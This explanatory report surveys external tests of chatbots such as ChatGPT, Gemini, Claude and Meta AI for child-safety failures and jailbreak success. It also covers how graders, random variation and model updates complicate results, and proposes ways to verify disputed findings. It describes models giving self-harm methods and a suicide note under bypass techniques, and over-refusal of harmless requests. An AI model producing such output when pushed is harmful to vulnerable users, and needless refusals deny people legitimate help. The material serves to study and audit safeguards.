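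To test age prediction, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days in which they sounded like children and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. Seven days is too short to show that this process fails, but the test does show that a child can state their age and still spend a week outside the teen version. It also shows that information available to the model doesn't necessarily trigger the account rules, which are a separate layer.

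The institute found that teenagers could leave Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, during hours set by a parent. OpenAI confirmed this and said it had designed the feature that way. Their disagreement is about how much control parents should have, so further testing would not resolve it.

### *Safety Not Found*

CCDH reported on ChatGPT again in November 2026, in *Safety Not Found*. Researchers simulated children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, or 82% when they used simple bypass techniques, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That article is based on a CCDH press release and gets the group's name wrong. The harmful responses included suggested ways to self-harm and a goodbye letter for a 13-year-old. Parents almost never received an alert.

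This is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding, published less than seven weeks earlier, that ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods. CCDH may have used more manipulative prompts or a broader definition of harm, or OpenAI may have changed the product. Newsroom America doesn't report the number of prompts, the test dates, the grading rules or any reply from OpenAI, so readers can't tell from its article why the findings differ.

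The 82% figure is also ambiguous. If CCDH used the bypass techniques on every prompt, they worked 82% of the time. If it used them only on the 59% of prompts that had not already produced a harmful response, and the 82% includes the harmful responses produced without them, they worked about 70% of the time.

CCDH's result on parental alerts seems to confirm the institute's, but OpenAI's objection applies to both tests if CCDH also started its conversations soon after linking the accounts. To rule this out, CCDH would need to publish how long each account had been linked.

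According to CCDH, "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". That is an understandable demand from people concerned about suicide, but by that standard the difference between 41% and 4% is irrelevant, although it would matter a great deal to parents.

### Cisco's attacks on fifteen models

Security firms tend to test models rather than consumer products. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also analysed 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on six of the models:

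| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's resistance to single prompts doesn't reliably predict its resistance to a persistent attacker. They also point out that one setting can change the result by 45 percentage points, as the two Grok rows show. A customer using a product built on Grok might not know which setting the product's developer chose.

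The last row is odd because an attacker in a long conversation can always send the single prompt that worked, so persistence alone should not make attacks less successful. The likely explanation is that the two tests used different material. For example, the single prompts included attempts to get profanity and specialised advice, while the conversations covered subjects from murder to bomb threats. The increases for the other models may therefore also be partly due to the material rather than the attacker's persistence.

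Cisco's percentages are shares of attacks, not conversations, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. If Cisco divided its attacks evenly among the models, the 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 represents about 52 successes in 97 conversations. These might all have occurred in about 11 conversations or been spread over 52, so anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations could have included at least one success.

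Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels that recorded each success. They state that they tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. Cisco adds newer models to a public leaderboard, which is useful but is not an independent replication. The report contains no replies from the companies.

A percentage from one test can also appear in coverage of another. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* describes a separate Cisco test, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also includes the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%". That figure matches Grok's result in the May report, which covered many kinds of harm, but Grok was not among the three chatbots named in the article.

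### Why the percentages disagree

Two tests of Meta AI gave very different results. It helped in 97% of CCDH's cases, but in a June 2026 audit, only 5% of attacks on it succeeded, the lowest rate of any consumer app tested. For that audit, *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 multi-turn attacks in English and French on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. They attribute Meta AI's result to a filter that blocks requests before the model can respond.

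Meta said it had fixed the problem, so it may have added or improved that filter after CCDH's test. But the two tests also differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. Steel and colleagues tried to get chatbots to write harmful content and counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot produced the content in full. A filter is more likely to recognise such a request than a question about a school map, which looks harmless without the earlier messages.

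ChatGPT and the models behind it have an equally confusing record:

| Test | What the testers used | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | Teen accounts | Responses that helped a user who hinted at violence | 61% |
| Common Sense Media | Teen accounts after the August launch | Replies without a crisis resource when one was needed | 26% |
| *Safety Not Found* | Simulated children | Responses judged harmful, without and with bypass techniques | 41% and 82% |
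| Cisco | GPT-5.4 without a product's filters | Successful attacks in longer conversations | 25% |
| Steel and colleagues | Developer interface | Attacks that produced the harmful content in full | 62% |
| Steel and colleagues | Consumer app | Attacks that produced the harmful content in full | 38% |

Averaging these figures or arranging them by date would not show whether ChatGPT is improving. Even the last two, which come from the same attacks, are hard to compare directly, because the app mostly used a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues reached through the developer interface, and sometimes a more powerful one. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the app's extra safeguards or its choice of model produced the lower figure. For Gemini, the app did no better than the developer interface (67% against 62%).

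Ratings from one organisation can be just as hard to compare over time. In 2025 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, according to the radio station KPUG. It raised the rating to "high risk" that October and to "unacceptable" a year later. But the institute had added tests of severe harms and longer crisis conversations in the meantime, and it warns against using the last two assessments to measure how the product changed.

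The headline figures also leave out false refusals. Steel and colleagues deliberately excluded them, arguing that companies have a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that refuses too much because it loses them customers. Even if that is true, someone choosing between two products can't use the figures to compare how often each refuses harmless requests. Meta AI's blocking, which Steel and colleagues describe as blunt, may also stop many harmless requests.

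### What the testers stand to gain

ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. If the funding has any influence, it would probably make the group more lenient. But the group gave ChatGPT its worst rating and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product, so the funding is not a good reason to dismiss its criticism, though it would be a better reason to look closely at a favourable review.

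CCDH, by contrast, benefits from finding a high failure rate, because it campaigns for stronger protection and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Cisco has commercial interests on both sides. It provides security to businesses, which have more reason to buy it if AI models look vulnerable, but *Shields up* also describes Cisco's collaboration with Anthropic and its access to a specialised OpenAI model. If vendors won't disclose results from tests with longer conversations, Conley and Chang advise buyers to commission independent ones, which is similar to their own team's work.

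These interests are less likely to affect how a tester records replies than choices such as which prompts to send, whether to count a missing hotline as a failure, and which of several percentages to put in the headline. They are not evidence that a tester recorded any reply incorrectly.

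## Verifying and settling a disputed finding

A finding is a tester's claim that a platform failed in a stated way under stated conditions. Companies often respond to a finding by addressing something else. For example, Google and OpenAI told GAO that their chatbots had improved since the spring. They may well have been right, but neither contradicted anything GAO had found.

### Four kinds of dispute

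Most arguments over test results concern one of four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Question | Example | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the output occur? | Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings | The full transcript, matched to the company's logs for the same account and time |
| Was it harmful? | OpenAI found fault with only three of the 325 ChatGPT replies it reviewed after GAO's test | Verdicts from experts who read the whole conversation and do not know whose platform wrote it |
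| Was the test realistic? | OpenAI said parental alerts start working only hours after a parent and teenager link accounts | A second test that changes only the disputed condition |
| Does it still occur? | Google said that GAO had tested older models | Repeated attempts on the current version, with new prompts as well as the original ones |

A company that calls a test "flawed" should say which question it is disputing. After CCDH's test, OpenAI criticized the method but did not deny that ChatGPT had written the replies, so the two sides did not dispute the first question.

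GAO and OpenAI used different standards. Experts could apply either or both, but they can't settle the second question until the two sides agree on one.

### Nine steps and a crossword

Suppose a newspaper has a puzzle chatbot that may give hints for the weekly crossword but must not reveal answers before Saturday. Ana, a reader, tries 40 different prompts once each and reports that the chatbot gave away answers 12 times. The newspaper doubts her report. She and the newspaper could settle the dispute in nine steps.

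1. Preserve the transcripts and account identifiers. Ana saves all 40 conversations, including the 28 in which she got nothing, with her account name and the exact times.
2. Match them to the company's logs. The newspaper finds all 40 conversations. Its log marks one of the 12 replies as blocked, but Ana's screen recording shows the answer for two seconds before the filter removes it. Both records are accurate.
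3. Record the versions. Ana used version 5 of the chatbot. The newspaper has since released version 6, but it has kept a copy of version 5 with its original filters and instructions.
4. Repeat the test on the old version. An engineer sends each prompt ten more times, and 84 of the 400 replies seem to contain an answer.
5. Grade blind, with at least two experts. Two crossword setters read Ana's 12 replies and the engineer's 84 in random order, mixed with ordinary hints, and a third setter decides where they disagree. They confirm nine of Ana's 12 and 64 of the 84. The rest are permitted hints.
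6. Rate the severity. Eight of Ana's nine confirmed replies gave away one answer each, and one gave away every "down" answer.
7. Fix the flaw. The newspaper discovers that its filter checks only "across" answers, and only after the reply appears. It corrects both mistakes in version 7.
8. Have someone other than the company retest. A university puzzle club sends the original prompts and 100 new ones to version 7. The original prompts no longer work, but three of the new ones do. The club also asks for 200 permitted hints. The chatbot refuses 30, whereas version 5 refused ten.
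9. Publish both accounts. Ana and the newspaper each write their own, using the same table of results.

Ana overcounted, but she found a real fault. The repair reduced the fault but didn't eliminate it, and it made the chatbot less useful to people who wanted hints.

Ana can complete the first step alone, but the next two require the newspaper's help. If it refused, her finding would remain unverified but not refuted. User privacy would be a poor excuse for refusing, because the conversations are her own. A company should preserve the tested version as soon as it receives a report, since it may replace that version within weeks.

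### Random variation and new versions

A chatbot can refuse a question and answer it a minute later, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this on four small open models. Each model received 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random choices). A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced replies with more than one label.

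Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts received mixed labels. Larsen attributes this partly to the grader's inconsistency and partly to small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic. Requests whose harm is debatable varied most. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

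Larsen recommends up to ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature. This is sensible for measuring how a model usually behaves, but a dispute may be about a rare failure. If a platform gives a harmful reply one time in 20, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time.

Model updates also make findings harder to verify. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service, but the study was so small that the failure could also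 have been chance.

A company can also test the wrong product by accident if it uses the developer interface to check a finding from the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that the two can differ in training as well as in filters, even when they share an underlying model.

Failing to reproduce a finding on a new version does not refute it, because the finding was about the old version and an update may have fixed the flaw. To refute it, the company would need logs showing that the reply never appeared. Many failed attempts on the preserved old version would show only that the reply was either rare or misreported.

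### Compliant answers and useful ones

Early research on jailbreaks often counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a method with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. They found that the model complied, but its replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent and of no use to an attacker.

Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero. For other replies, it averages two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how specific the reply is and one for how convincing:

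score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A fluent reply with no usable detail might get 0 for specificity and 0.5 for being convincing, for an overall score of 0.25. A grader that only checks for refusals would give it 1.

The researchers compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overrated replies by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, while StrongREJECT's main version overrated them by 0.01. One reason for the gap is that the methods that make a model most willing to answer tend to make its answers worse. The researchers saw this in a model without safety training and in GPT-4o's answers to harmless exam questions.

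Although claims about some individual methods were exaggerated, the models were still vulnerable. An attacker who chose the best of 37 methods for each question would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models in the main comparison.

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, the grader they were testing, but it also did well in a later comparison. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six graders on two sets of replies that people had labelled. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. JADES, a newer grader that breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did better on both sets (92.3% and 95.2%), including the one its developers had not compiled.

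A grader can also get the total nearly right while misjudging many individual replies. People judged 73 of the 330 replies in Mu's second set to be successful attacks. Mu's percentages imply that one grader, JailbreakBench, flagged about 85 replies, but about 30 of those were wrong, and it missed 18 of the 73. Those errors might be tolerable for estimating an average, but not for deciding whether one disputed reply was harmful.

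The reliability of AI graders also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between graders and warns against treating any single grader's success rate as the truth. AI graders are therefore useful for sorting thousands of replies, but human experts should judge the disputed ones.

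Experts should also report how often they agreed, with a correction for chance. In Larsen's study, two AI graders gave the same label 89% of the time, but most replies were refusals, and the figures imply that the graders would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.62.

### Two precedents from GAO

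GAO had a routine for informing the organisations it tested long before it began testing chatbots. Kutz (2007), who headed the unit that ran covert tests of federal agencies, described the routine to Congress in *Investigative Operations*. Once an operation ends, investigators brief the members of Congress who requested it. They then hold a "corrective action briefing" with the tested body, where they reveal the test, share the results and, if necessary, suggest remedies. GAO publishes its report only after both briefings. If investigators discover a significant and immediate threat to public safety, they stop the operation and alert law enforcement.

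This order is worth copying because the tested body can't prepare for the test, but it can point out errors and begin repairs before the public learns of the weakness. However, Kutz does not mention a routine retest, and his unit mostly tested government agencies, which answer to Congress. A chatbot company could attend such a briefing and then do nothing.

The second precedent shows why a retest matters. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests in which Pentagon teams tried to break into weapon systems under development. In one case, the programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor for not carrying it out.

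The review also reports that some officials dismissed results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers don't face testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access helped simulate more capable attackers. One team had 41 hours with a system, whereas a determined adversary could spend months or years.

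Both sides had a point, because inside information makes a test easier and a short deadline makes it harder. They could have repeated the test without the inside information to measure its effect. But the testers often needed only simple techniques (one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds), so special access probably doesn't explain most of their success.

Some defence officials were confident in their systems but had no test results to support this, and listed their security controls instead. AI companies do much the same when they respond to a failed test by saying they have multiple layers of protection. Defence officials were able to give technical comments on a draft of the GAO report before publication, according to CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems*.

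One Pentagon test official also objected to measuring how long a break-in takes, because a few hours or days make no difference to an attacker who has months. The objection applies less to chatbots, where a delay may discourage people with little skill or patience, but it is still a reason not to put too much weight on the 12 hours in GAO's chatbot test.

### Who decides, and whether anyone retests

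| Channel | Who decides | Does a retest follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Private flaw report | The company | Only if the company arranges one or the tester still has access |
| GAO covert test | GAO judges the result; Congress and the company decide what to do | Not routinely |
| EU platform audit | The auditor gives an opinion; the European Commission can enforce the law | Partly, through the next yearly audit |
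| Subpoena | Investigators choose what to demand; a court can rule on objections | No |
| State lawsuit | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle | Only if a court order or settlement requires it |

In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before publishing. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with standard report forms and disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs. It also proposes a shared way to send reports to every company that might have the same flaw. Such a channel would have suited GAO's test, in which common techniques worked on four platforms.

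Longpre and colleagues also call for legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Without it, testers who prove that a safeguard failed may also prove that they broke the company's terms of use. The simplest protection is a promise by the company not to sue or ban people who follow agreed rules. Such a promise doesn't bind prosecutors, though, and someone still has to decide who acted in good faith. Critics have less protection than they may think if the company makes that decision.

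Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations. The report must justify rejecting any of them and describe any alternative measures. This is much better than a press statement because the company can't ignore the inconvenient points. But the audit checks compliance with the Act, not a particular tester's finding, and it covers only services that the Commission has designated.

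A subpoena, a legal order to hand over records or testify, can help settle whether an output occurred because it can obtain logs that a company won't share voluntarily. In Florida, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reviewing ChatGPT conversations with the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the state Attorney General's Office.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Oregon followed on November 17 with a $2.035 billion claim in Multnomah County Circuit Court, announced in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026).

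Oregon accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's consumer protection law by presenting ChatGPT as safe for children, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The complaint alleges that the teen version has safeguards users can easily bypass and that it failed to alert parents when children asked about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB, but it had responded to earlier lawsuits by pointing to its parental controls and other protections.

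In such a case, the court has to decide whether OpenAI misled consumers, which is a different question from how often its safeguards fail. A company could lose over rare failures if it had promised perfect safety, and might win despite frequent failures if it had openly disclosed them.

The court can still settle factual disputes during the case, because each side can demand the other's records and question its experts. If Oregon's evidence about parental alerts comes from test accounts, OpenAI will probably argue again that the accounts had not been linked long enough, but this time the state can demand the logs. However, a lawsuit can take years, and by then the tested version will be long out of use. A settlement could also leave the facts undecided.

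### When the proof is dangerous

A transcript detailed enough to convince every reader that a chatbot gave dangerous help would also give them that help. GAO dealt with a similar problem in its weapons review by leaving details of the weaknesses out of the public report and offering Congress a classified briefing. This is reasonable if the people briefed can act on what they learn, but customers and rival companies have to trust GAO about the details it left out.

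Researchers can sometimes avoid secrecy by asking less dangerous questions. Souly and colleagues used forbidden questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing the replies would add little risk. But a filter designed to stop weapons advice may respond differently to milder questions, so this approach can't settle a dispute about weapons advice.

If the transcript has to stay secret, the tester can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the transcript can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. A forged transcript also has a hash, so the tester still needs a match with the company's logs to show that the transcript is genuine. The company could publish hashes of those logs every day to show that it hasn't altered them.

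A third party, such as a government testing institute or a panel appointed by both sides, then has to read both sets of records. It would compare the transcript with the logs, arrange blind grading and oversee the retest, but publish only the answers to the four questions. For example, it might report that the reply occurred, that both experts considered it dangerous, that the tester had no special access, and that three of 100 new attempts succeeded on the current version.

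Readers would have to trust the third party, but it would have less reason than the tester or the company to prefer a particular result, as long as neither could dismiss it or withhold its fee. It would also need a fixed deadline. It could read the records on the company's premises and keep no copies, to avoid accumulating working attacks that someone might steal.

GAO's chatbot test would be a good first case. With GAO's evidence and the three replies that OpenAI faulted, the third party could say in one sentence whether those replies contained the essential parts of the plan, without revealing any of it.
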